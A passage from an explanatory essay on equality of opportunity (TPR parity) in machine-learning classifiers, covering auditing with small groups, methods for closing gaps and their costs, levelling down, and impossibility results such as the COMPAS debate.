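Himmelreich and colleagues instead ask whether a classifier performs well enough for every group, and they offer two ways to assign the burden of proof. An optimist assumes it does until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist assumes it doesn't. For each group, the optimist adds 1.64 standard errors to the observed rate and the pessimist subtracts the same amount. Each then reports the lowest value among the groups. For the 25 female DJs, with an observed TPR of 0.56, the optimist's value is 0.72 and the pessimist's is 0.40.

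The pessimist's version encourages a developer to gather data, because a larger sample raises the lower bound if the observed rate stays the same. The optimist's version can discourage it, because the larger sample also lowers the upper bound. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing portions of standard datasets, and found that both scores tended to rise with more data. This is only partly reassuring, because the additional data also improved the models. A company that only tests an existing model on more people would still see its optimistic score fall on average. The pessimist's formula also repeats the Wald error in tiny groups. If a classifier recognises both members of a group of two, the standard error is zero and the formula treats a TPR of 100% as certain.

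### What to do in practice

It is best to deal with small cells before the test. For *meval*, a paper on software for evaluating medical classifiers, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a chest X-ray test set by drawing 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all available images where there were fewer. Such oversampling doesn't bias a TPR if the images within each group and class are chosen at random. But with 35 patients, a TPR of 0.7 still has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 320 patients.

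Published results should include the count behind every TPR, along with an interval. Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval, which has a nonzero width even when the TPR is 0% or 100%. For two people recognised out of two, it runs from 34% to 100%, and for 14 out of 25, from 37% to 73%. These figures assume that the observations are independent, but ten X-rays of one patient contain less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients.

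Testing many classes also produces false alarms. With 28 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant gap is 76% even if the classifier treats everyone equally. Sutariya and Petersen's software applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the 28 p-values to be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps in small classes even harder to detect.

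An auditor also has to name the comparison group. Sutariya and Petersen's software compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, who differ in both sex and age. Ferrara and colleagues would compare women under 25 with everyone else. The two methods can give different gaps for the same classifier.

For the three occupations above, a useful report would give the counts and intervals for each class, along with both the ordinary RMS TPR gap (0.115) and the corrected one (0.087). It would describe the DJ gap as unresolved, because the data are compatible with both a 34-point disadvantage for women and a small advantage. If the auditor can't find more female DJs to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking for other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses and how they relate to the sensitive attribute.

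## What does it take to close the gaps, and what does it cost?

The easiest way to close a TPR gap is to keep the trained classifier as it is and change how its output becomes a decision. If the classifier computes a score, it can be enough to choose a different cut-off for each group.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues work out the cut-offs from a sample of people whose scores, groups and true labels are known. The developer draws each group's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR. A horizontal line across the chart marks a single TPR, and the cut-offs where it meets the groups' curves satisfy equality of opportunity. Each height of the line gives a different solution, so the developer picks the height that minimizes the loss from errors.

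The invented lender from the first section uses a cut-off of 60 for everyone. It accepts 28 of 40 orange repayers (a TPR of 0.70) and 8 of 20 blue ones (0.40). Another 8 blue repayers and 8 blue defaulters score between 40 and 59. If their scores are spread evenly over that range, lowering the blue cut-off to 45 lets in 6 of each. The blue TPR rises to 14/20, or 0.70, but the blue FPR also rises, from 0.20 to 0.50.

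Suppose the lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $150 on each default.

| Rule | Orange cut-off | Blue cut-off | TPR, orange and blue | FPR, orange and blue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 60 | 80 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.10 | $1,900 |
| Best common cut-off | 60 | 60 | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.20 | $1,800 |
| Equality of opportunity | 60 | 45 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.50 | $1,500 |
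| Equalised odds | lottery from 40 to 79 | 45 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | $1,200 |

(By coincidence, the cut-offs of 60 and 45 also give both groups a selection rate of 0.60.)

Equalised odds is harder to reach because both groups have to be at the same point on the chart. The blue curve never rises above the orange one, since the score separates blue repayers from blue defaulters less well. To match the blue group at a TPR of 0.70, the lender has to make worse decisions about orange applicants. It can accept everyone who scores 80 or more, refuse everyone below 40, and give everyone in between the same two-thirds chance of a loan, whether they score 40 or 79. It then accepts 28 orange repayers, as before, but 10 defaulters instead of 8.

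Equality of opportunity needs no lottery if the curves are continuous, because a horizontal line then meets each of them. A coarse score can require a lottery. If the lender knew only that an applicant scored "40 to 59", it would have to accept blue applicants in that band with probability three-quarters.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to the 301,536 US credit scores from the first section, dividing borrowers into Asian, black, Hispanic and white groups. They simulated a lender for whom a loan is profitable if the borrower's chance of not defaulting is above 82%, and calculated the most profitable cut-offs under each rule.

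| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity costs this lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds costs 19.8%, because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the group with the least informative scores. In these data, the scores are most accurate for white borrowers, and equality of opportunity lets the lender keep using that accuracy.

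The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages, because the profits are simulated for one break-even point and the records cover default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equality of opportunity puts the cost of poor predictions on the right party, the lender. Under a common cut-off, a group whose scores predict repayment badly loses loans, and its members can do little about it. Under equality of opportunity, the lender absorbs the extra defaults, so it has an incentive to reduce them by collecting better information. This incentive is weaker if the lender can pass the cost on to borrowers or avoid it by lending less to everyone.

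### Correcting labels when there are many classes

A classifier with 28 occupations has no single score to cut. Putzel and Lee therefore correct the labels themselves, using a linear program, a standard method for finding the lowest cost when the cost and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. It works as follows:

1. From people whose true classes are known, estimate each group's confusion matrix. Let $Z^a_{kj}$ be the share of people in group $a$ and true class $j$ whom the classifier labels $k$.
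2. Let $P^a_{ik}$ be the probability of changing label $k$ to label $i$ for someone in group $a$. These probabilities are the unknowns.
3. Write the new confusion matrix in terms of the unknowns:

$$W^a_{ij}=\sum_k P^a_{ik}\,Z^a_{kj}.$$

4. Require the diagonals of the new matrices to be equal across groups, which is TPR parity for every class.
5. Among all the solutions, find the one with the lowest expected cost of errors.
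6. For each new person, draw a label at random using the probabilities for their group and original label.

The last step is essential. Suppose a classifier recognises 140 of 200 male surgeons (a TPR of 0.70) but only 60 of 100 female surgeons (0.60). The developer can close the gap by letting each man labelled "surgeon" keep that label with probability 6/7, which lowers the men's TPR to 0.60. If the developer instead gave each person their most probable label, all of these men would still be labelled "surgeon" and the gap would return.

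The program could also raise the women's TPR, but that may cause more errors. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of the female surgeons as nurses and correctly labels 270 of 300 female nurses. Relabelling a third of the women in the nurse class as surgeons would correct the labels of 10 surgeons but misclassify 90 nurses. The correction uses only groups and predicted labels, so it can't relabel just the surgeons. Relabelling a seventh of the men in the surgeon class misclassifies only 20 surgeons, so a program that minimises errors would make that change instead. Either change also has small effects on other classes, which the program would have to even out.

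Putzel and Lee tested the method on 117 synthetic datasets, each with three classes and 1,000 people. They varied the number and sizes of the groups, the rarity of the classes and the size of the original gaps. They ran the program eight times on each dataset, once for each combination of four fairness criteria and two loss functions. The unweighted loss counts every error equally. The weighted loss divides each error by the frequency of that combination of group and class, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

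With the unweighted loss, 30% of the runs produced a classifier that never predicted one of the classes for at least one group, compared with 0.2% with the weighted loss. Never predicting a rare class for any group adds few errors and leaves no TPR gap for that class, because its TPR is zero for every group. The weighted loss gave a higher mean TPR but a lower overall accuracy.

The results on real data were less encouraging. Putzel and Lee used their strictest criterion, which equalises every cell of the confusion matrices. The disparity fell to zero by construction on the data used to compute the correction. They then computed the correction on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this until everyone had been in a test set.

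| Dataset | People | Accuracy before and after | Mean difference between cells, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the US bar exam | 22,406 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The correction made the classifier less accurate on all four datasets and reduced the disparity only on the largest. The program has one unknown for every pair of labels in every group, so 28 occupations and two groups give 1,568 unknowns. Small samples give poor estimates of the confusion matrices, so the program corrects gaps that arose by chance.

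### Penalising gaps during training

Both corrections use a person's group when making a decision, so they can treat two people with the same score or label differently because of their race or sex. This may be illegal. Romanov and colleagues warn that anti-discrimination law limits such use in employment and education, even when the purpose is to reduce bias. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or sex.

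A training penalty avoids using the group at the moment of decision. During training, a classifier adjusts its internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Romanov and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The version of the penalty that works better on census data measures how closely the classifier's confidence in a person's true class varies with that person's name. It represents each name as a list of numbers that reflect associations with sex, race and age, so training requires no group labels. Like TPR parity, the penalty compares people within each true class. The classifier doesn't need the names after training.

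On the Adult census records, this version reduced the RMS TPR gap between women and men from 0.299 to 0.163, while the mean TPR of the two income classes fell only from 0.795 to 0.790. The race gap fell from 0.120 to 0.080. A stronger penalty reduced the gender gap to 0.046 but lowered the mean TPR by 7.3%. Eliminating the gender gap would have lowered the mean TPR to 50%, no better than putting everyone in the same class.

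These conditions were favourable because the census records contain no names, so Romanov and colleagues generated names to match each person's sex and race. On the occupation biographies, which come with real names, the penalty at best reduced the gap from 0.173 to 0.165. The classifier had more than 11,000 inputs and overfitted, learning details of the training data that did not carry over to new biographies. On the training data, the gap with the penalty was only 0.05. Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies worked much better, reducing the gap from 0.173 to 0.111 and the mean TPR only from 0.788 to 0.785.

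Shen and colleagues penalised the gap more directly. Their penalty adds up, for each true class $y$ and group $a$, the difference between the group's average loss and the average loss of the whole class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\sum_{y,a}\left|\mathcal{L}^{y,a}-\mathcal{L}^{y}\right|.$$

Within each true class, a group's loss is roughly the negative logarithm of its TPR, so equalizing the losses tends to equalize the TPRs. On tweets labelled happy or sad, the penalty reduced the gap between two dialects of English from 40.2 to 10.8 points, while accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.0%.

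Accuracy rose because dialect predicted mood in the training data but not in the test data. In the training set, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. In the test set, both dialects had equal numbers of each. An ordinary classifier learned to use dialect as a clue to mood, which stopped working in the test. If the test data had had the same imbalance as the training data, that clue would have been useful, and removing it could well have lowered accuracy. Whether closing a gap appears to lower accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the test data contain the same correlations as the training data.

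Reweighting the training examples to offset the imbalance gave the best accuracy, 76.2%, with a gap of 14.7 points. A developer who can rebalance the data should try that before designing a special loss.

### Removing information about the group

Erasure methods, such as INLP, which Han and colleagues tested, are meant to remove information about a person's group from the numerical representation of a text.

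*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) first predicts the group from the representation, then applies a different series of reversible changes to each predicted group until the groups have nearly the same distribution. Afterwards, new classifiers trained to guess the group did no better than always guessing the most common group. The table compares these results with those of two older erasure methods.

| Method | Accuracy, biographies | RMS TPR gap, biographies | Accuracy, tweets | RMS TPR gap, tweets |
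|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.0% | 0.164 | 75.8% | 0.156 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 71.0% | 0.094 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 73.3% | 0.079 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 73.1% | 0.084 |

MUtE keeps far more accuracy than its rivals on the biographies, but on the tweets both rivals are more accurate and have smaller gaps.

None of the methods closes the gaps completely, and trying to do so by erasing gender information is likely to reduce accuracy substantially on the biographies. If a representation contained no information about gender, any classifier using it would predict each occupation at the same rate for women and men. Even a perfect classifier would violate this condition, called demographic parity, on these data. Complete erasure therefore removes information that an accurate classifier needs, and it does not guarantee equal TPRs within an occupation.

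Saillenfest found a way to use the same technique that loses less accuracy. Because the changes are reversible, they can turn the representation of a woman's biography into what a similar man's might look like, and the reverse. Training on 50,000 originals and their 50,000 counterparts, with the same occupation label for each pair, reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.105 and accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. On the tweets, the gap fell from 0.155 to 0.109 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The classifier still receives information about gender, but its training data make that information less useful for predicting the label.

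Both kinds of method need group labels for at least some people. Shao and colleagues tried to do without them, using the short self-descriptions that people write on Stack Exchange profiles. Their method finds patterns that the representations of people's answers share with their self-descriptions, and removes the 50 strongest. A classifier then uses what is left to predict whether an answer is helpful.

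On Stack Overflow, this cut the TPR gap between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points and accuracy from 67.4% to 65.1%. Erasure with actual country labels left a gap of 3.4 points and an accuracy of 66.8%, though it removed fewer patterns. Removing 50 random patterns left the gap at 10.8 points, so discarding information alone does not explain the improvement.

The results varied by site and attribute. On the English-language site, the country gap fell only from 10.1 to 9.4 points. On Stack Overflow, the gender gap rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points, and the classifier also became less accurate. Half of the answers are helpful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, which makes the losses in accuracy larger than they look. On the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% when the method reduced the country gap, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

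### Weighing a language model's reasoning

A developer who prompts a general language model usually can't retrain it. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly improve accuracy by generating many lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote of the answers. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to votes that rested on biased reasoning.

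They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from questions designed to expose stereotypes and had GPT-4o-mini mark each step as biased or unbiased. They then trained a small model on these labels to score how fair a step is. For a new decision, the system generates 32 lines of reasoning and averages the scores of the steps in each. A line with an average score of $r$ gets a weight in the vote proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ gives fairness more influence.

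In one example, the model had to judge whether a defendant was likely to reoffend. One line of reasoning, based on higher reoffending rates among people of the defendant's race and age, led to "high risk" and scored 0.699. Another, based on the absence of prior charges, led to "low risk" and scored 0.931. The second vote counts about 3.2 times as much as the first when $\tau=0.2$, and the first has almost no weight when $\tau=0.01$.

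On a four-occupation version of the biographies task, this narrowed the gender gap by more than 20% with a small Llama model, without a significant loss of accuracy, and by roughly 33% with Mistral 7B. Simply instructing the model to avoid bias also helped in some tests, though it reduced accuracy substantially. But the method did not always improve TPR parity. When Mistral predicted reoffending, the method produced a larger TPR gap between black and white defendants than an ordinary majority vote did, although the combined gap in TPR and FPR was smaller.

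The scoring model rates the wording of the reasoning, which is only loosely related to what determines the answer. Hall and colleagues found that a line that mentioned a racial stereotype without acting on it scored 0.744, while one that used race in its conclusion scored 0.745. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges on 75% of the steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. The models making the decisions were small and date from 2024, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for current models.

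### When an institution buys the classifier

Many organisations buy a classifier and can adjust only its output. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied this situation at a public college in Ontario. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers built a stand-in for such a system from 168,550 student records, then applied six published corrections to its output without changing the model itself.

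The positive class is "will succeed", so TPR is the share of successful students whom the system correctly leaves alone. A false positive is a struggling student whom the system does not flag to an adviser. The table shows the results for women and men among 42,138 students in the test set.

| Correction | TPR, women | TPR, men | FPR, women | FPR, men | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
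| None | 0.966 | 0.931 | 0.561 | 0.406 | – |
| One retuned cut-off for everyone | 0.977 | 0.949 | 0.609 | 0.450 | 942 |
| A separate small model for each group | 0.966 | 0.931 | 0.561 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 0.941 | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.341 | 1,688 |
| Flipping predictions judged biased | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.837 | 0.734 | 4,842 |
| Replacing predictions that depend on group | 0.966 | 0.931 | 0.561 | 0.406 | 0 |
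| Equal shares predicted to succeed | 0.593 | 0.635 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 14,329 |

Only one correction nearly closed the TPR gap, reducing it from 3.5 points to 0.3, and it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. Of every 100 women who would not finish, the original system missed 56 and the corrected one missed 84. For men, the number rose from 41 to 73. In what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", a dashboard with only the TPR gap would show an improvement even though far fewer struggling students would get help.

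The last correction in the table aims for demographic parity by setting each group's cut-off so that about half its members are predicted to succeed. It cut both TPRs by at least 30 points and flagged about half of all students, while the college's advisers can handle only 8% to 25%. It also left a TPR gap in the opposite direction.

Two of the corrections also helped the wrong group when McConvey and colleagues compared domestic and international students, because both, as implemented, treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of them predicted to succeed to 95.6%. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56%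 to 77%.

When the researchers instead gave priority to the group with the lower predicted success rate, the other correction cut the difference in predicted success rates from 16.1 to 8.6 points. It also caused the system to miss more struggling domestic students. These rates may not apply to a commercial product, since the study used a stand-in for one at a single college. But any buyer could make the same mistake about which group needs help, because the buyer must choose the group before running the correction.

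### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object that methods for equalising groups often work by serving the better-off group worse. They call this levelling down, after an older objection to egalitarianism in philosophy. If a clinic's software finds 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women, it can reach TPR parity by finding only 80% in men, which doesn't help any women.

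The definition of equality of opportunity allows this, and a small change in costs can make it the most profitable choice. At a loss of $150 per default, the invented lender's best way to equalise TPRs was to lower the blue cut-off. At a loss of $200, its best common cut-off would still be 60, but its best way to equalise TPRs would be a cut-off of 80 for both groups. It would then accept 12 orange repayers instead of 28 and 6 blue repayers instead of 8, so the rule would also harm the blue repayers it was meant to help.

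Training penalties can also narrow a gap by making the classifier worse for the better-served group. With two groups, the penalty of Shen and colleagues has the same effect as giving more weight to the group with the higher loss and less to the other. If $\lambda$ is larger than the better-served group's share of the training examples, that group's weight becomes negative, and training then pushes the classifier to do worse on it.

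The harm from levelling down depends on whether people compete for the benefit of a correct label. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another, so levelling down in medicine harms some patients and helps none. Surgeons do compete when a recruiter has only ten interviews to offer. If the classifier misses more of the male surgeons, some of those interviews may go to female surgeons it did recognise, making the recruiter's list more representative of the profession. Levelling down can then benefit the worse-served group, although the recruiter has fewer surgeons to choose from.

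One reply is to set a minimum TPR for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, or to maximise the lowest group TPR. The lender's options show how these approaches differ from minimising the gap.

| Cut-offs, orange and blue | TPR, orange and blue | TPR gap | Lowest TPR | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12 |
| 80, 80 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 4 |
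| 60, 45 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 18 |
| None (accept everyone) | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 40 |

The last three options have the same gap. Ranking them by lowest TPR correctly puts the cut-off of 80 below the starting point, but it puts accepting everyone first. The lender would then make no profit, because 40 defaults at $150 each cost as much as 60 repaid loans earn. The same problem arose at the Ontario college, where the correction with the best TPRs for both women and men missed more struggling students than any other. A rule that maximises the lowest TPR therefore also needs a limit on false positives or on the number of people the classifier may select.

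Hardt and colleagues prefer to improve the classifier first, with better features and more data, and to adjust its output only when it can't be improved further. A more accurate score can raise the TPR of the worse-served group without lowering any other group's or producing more false positives, which moving a cut-off cannot do.

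## Is an equal true positive rate the right thing to ask for?

To check TPR parity, an auditor compares people who share a true class, using recorded labels to determine that class. If the people who assigned the labels treated one group unfairly, a classifier can repeat their decisions and still have no TPR gap.

### When the record is unjust

Suppose a company trains a classifier to choose staff for promotion, using the decisions of past promotion boards as labels. It tests the classifier on 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group are capable of the senior job. The boards approved 80 of the capable men, 40 of the capable women and nobody else. The classifier accepts 90% of the people the boards approved and 10% of those they turned down, regardless of sex or ability.

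| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the boards | 40 | 80 |
| Approved by the boards and accepted by the classifier | 36 | 72 |
| TPR measured against the boards' verdicts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Capable people accepted by the classifier, out of 100 | 42 | 74 |
| TPR measured against ability | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Going by the recorded labels, the false positive rates are also equal, at 0.10, so the classifier satisfies equalised odds. But a capable man is almost twice as likely as a capable woman to get the promotion.

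A classifier that judges ability perfectly would also have a recorded TPR of 1 for both sexes, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity too. But it would accept 60 of the 160 women and 20 of the 120 men whom the boards turned down, giving recorded FPRs of 0.38 and 0.17. An auditor who insisted on equalised odds would reject this classifier and keep the one that copies the boards.

Labels used to predict crime can be wrong because they record arrests, not offences. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending must therefore have done so, and if the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, error rates computed from arrests are misleading. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) adds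 that the bias is worst for minor offences such as drug use. Some developers therefore predict arrests for violent crime, where researchers expect less bias. Hardt and colleagues warn that the label may be unreliable or biased, and that checking it requires knowledge of the field.

The labels in the occupation biographies are more reliable, since someone whose biography says "is a surgeon" usually is one. But the dataset contains only people who have an occupation. A woman whom a medical school rejected because of her sex isn't counted in the TPR for surgeons, so a classifier with no TPR gaps may treat surgeons fairly even though the profession unfairly kept women out.

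### The conflict with precision and false positive rates

Even with perfect labels, equal TPRs can conflict with other properties people want. Chouldechova derived the conflict from an identity that holds for any two-class classifier. With $p$ for a group's base rate,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

In a group of $N$ people, the classifier finds $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}\cdot N$ true positives. For each of these it makes $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ false positives, the ratio of wrong to right acceptances. Dividing the total number of false positives by the $(1-p)N$ people outside the class gives the FPR.

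Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in the class | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Not in the class | 500 | 800 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The FPRs follow from the other numbers, so no amount of clever engineering can make them equal. The conflict needs all three conditions, though. Equal TPRs and equal precision go together perfectly well here, as they did for the modified loan classifier, and the impossibility only appears when someone also demands equal FPRs. (Even then, equal base rates would remove it, and so would a classifier with no false positives.)

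The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for rating defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 of these defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years, so a rating with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

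COMPAS treats reoffending as the positive class, but the favourable class is "will not reoffend". The TPR for the favourable class is one minus the FPR that ProPublica reported. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS correctly classified a smaller share of black defendants than of white defendants, so ProPublica's complaint was about equality of opportunity in Hardt and colleagues' sense.

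Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. She also calculated that, to lower the black defendants' false positive rate to the white level while keeping precision equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who do reoffend. She suggests that letting precision differ may be better, at least in some cases.

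Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% belong to the positive class, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: its members have the same average score in every group.
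- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for everyone else.

Balance for the positive class corresponds to equal TPRs. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

The reason fits on one line. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate $p$. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of the positive and negative classes. Then $p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0=p$, and therefore

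$$m_0=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-m_1).$$

If two groups have the same $m_1$ but different base rates, their $m_0$ must differ unless $m_1=1$, which is perfect prediction. For example, with $m_1=0.7$ and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, $m_0$ is 0.30 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

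Calibrated scores can still give equal error rates, so the result goes too far when it is summarised, as it sometimes is, as "calibration is incompatible with equal error rates". Suppose each of the two groups above has only two scores. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, half the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In the other group, 32% score 0.5 and 68% score about 0.06. Both sets of scores can be calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.4 for everyone, both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Precision differs, at 0.8 and 0.5, as the identity requires. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when such scores exist and gives an algorithm that searches for the most accurate ones. Applied to COMPAS, the algorithm removed the disparity in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. A decision-maker has to give up equal precision above the cut-off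 and whatever accuracy the coarser scores lose.

### Different risks under one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a more basic objection, that a TPR gap is an expected result of holding everyone to the same standard.

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone whose chance is at least 60%. Each applicant is either strong, with a 90% chance, or weak, with a 30% chance, and the proportion of strong applicants differs between the two groups.

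| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants (accepted) | 60 | 30 |
| Weak applicants (refused) | 40 | 70 |
| Expected repayers among the strong | 54 | 27 |
| Expected repayers among the weak | 12 | 21 |
| TPR | 54/66 = 0.82 | 27/48 = 0.56 |

The lender treats strong applicants the same way in both groups, and weak applicants the same way in both groups. The TPRs still differ by 26 points because more of Y's repayers are weak applicants. To close the gap without refusing anyone it now accepts in X, the lender would have to accept about 41 of Y's weak applicants, of whom about 29 would default, while still refusing every weak applicant in X. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that such corrections apply different standards to equally risky people and can harm members of every group.

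This problem is called infra-marginality. A double standard would show at the margin, among people close to the cut-off, but a TPR is an average that also includes people far from it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), a study of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, found that infra-marginality can also make tests that compare precision, or how often decisions turn out to be right, misleading.

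Given this argument, I would not treat a TPR gap as proof of a double standard. But the argument assumes that the lender's scores are as good for Y as for X, which is often false. Suppose the lender collects income and credit history for applicants in X but knows only the neighbourhood of applicants in Y, who all live in the same one. It gives everybody in Y a score of 0.48, their average chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is still 0.6 for everyone, but the lender now refuses all 48 repayers in Y, and Y's TPR falls from 0.56 to 0.

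Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this case themselves. It resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, and they use it to show that calibration guarantees little. They recommend basing decisions on the most accurate risk estimates possible. That is good advice, but an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes may not know what better estimates would look like. A TPR of zero at least gives the auditor a reason to investigate. Requiring equality of opportunity would also give the lender a reason to collect the missing data.

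A second reply is that the example takes it as given that Y has fewer strong applicants. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, point out that economists often model qualifications as something people invest in, depending on how they expect an employer or lender to treat them. In one family of these models, the two groups start out identical, but if members of one group expect refusal, fewer of them pay for training. The employer then sees fewer qualified applicants from that group and refuses more of them, which confirms the expectation. An employer can therefore make perfectly accurate estimates and apply the same cut-off to everyone, yet still help to sustain the difference between the groups.

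Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always best. They write that a bank might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by using different standards, and that a university might want a diverse student body. But they deny that equal error rates would be a good guide in such cases. The lender's example partly supports them, since there is no reason to think 0.82 is the right TPR for Y if the aim is to break a cycle of low investment.

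### Identical statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot always settle these questions with more statistics from the same data. They construct two situations with different causes but identical statistics.

In both, the applicants are split evenly between two groups. In the first group, 88% would repay a loan, compared with 12% in the second.

- In Scenario I, the lender has a record of each applicant's financial activity. It reflects whether the person will repay, plus random noise, and has no other connection with the group. The lender also knows the group, or something that gives it away, such as the language the applicant speaks at home. The most accurate score adds a bonus for the first group and a penalty for the second.
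- In Scenario II, the lender knows each applicant's wealth. The first group is richer, and the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is simply wealth, and knowing the group would add nothing.

Most people would call the first score profiling and would be less troubled by the second. But Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that the scores, groups and outcomes match exactly. If the lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, their formulas give a TPR of about 98% for the first group and 50% for the second in both scenarios. Precision, selection rates and every other measure computed from predictions, labels and groups are also the same in both. Even with the input data, an auditor can't tell the scenarios apart without knowing what the inputs mean and how they came about.

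Correcting the score for equalised odds also has a different effect in each scenario. In Scenario I, it removes the bonus and the penalty, so the lender judges everyone by financial activity. In Scenario II, it adds a bonus and a penalty in the opposite direction, so a poorer applicant from the second group can score higher than a richer one from the first. Hardt and colleagues defend this as a form of affirmative action that puts the burden of uncertainty on the lender. They conclude that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a classifier is fair, but the test does find cases that need a closer look.

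### Changing the gender in a text

A direct way to look closer at a text classifier is to swap the gendered words in the texts, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, used this swap to define a second kind of TPR gap. The usual, statistical gap compares the TPR on women's biographies with the TPR on men's. Their causal gap compares the TPR on all the biographies in an occupation when every text has female words with the TPR on the same biographies when every text has male words.

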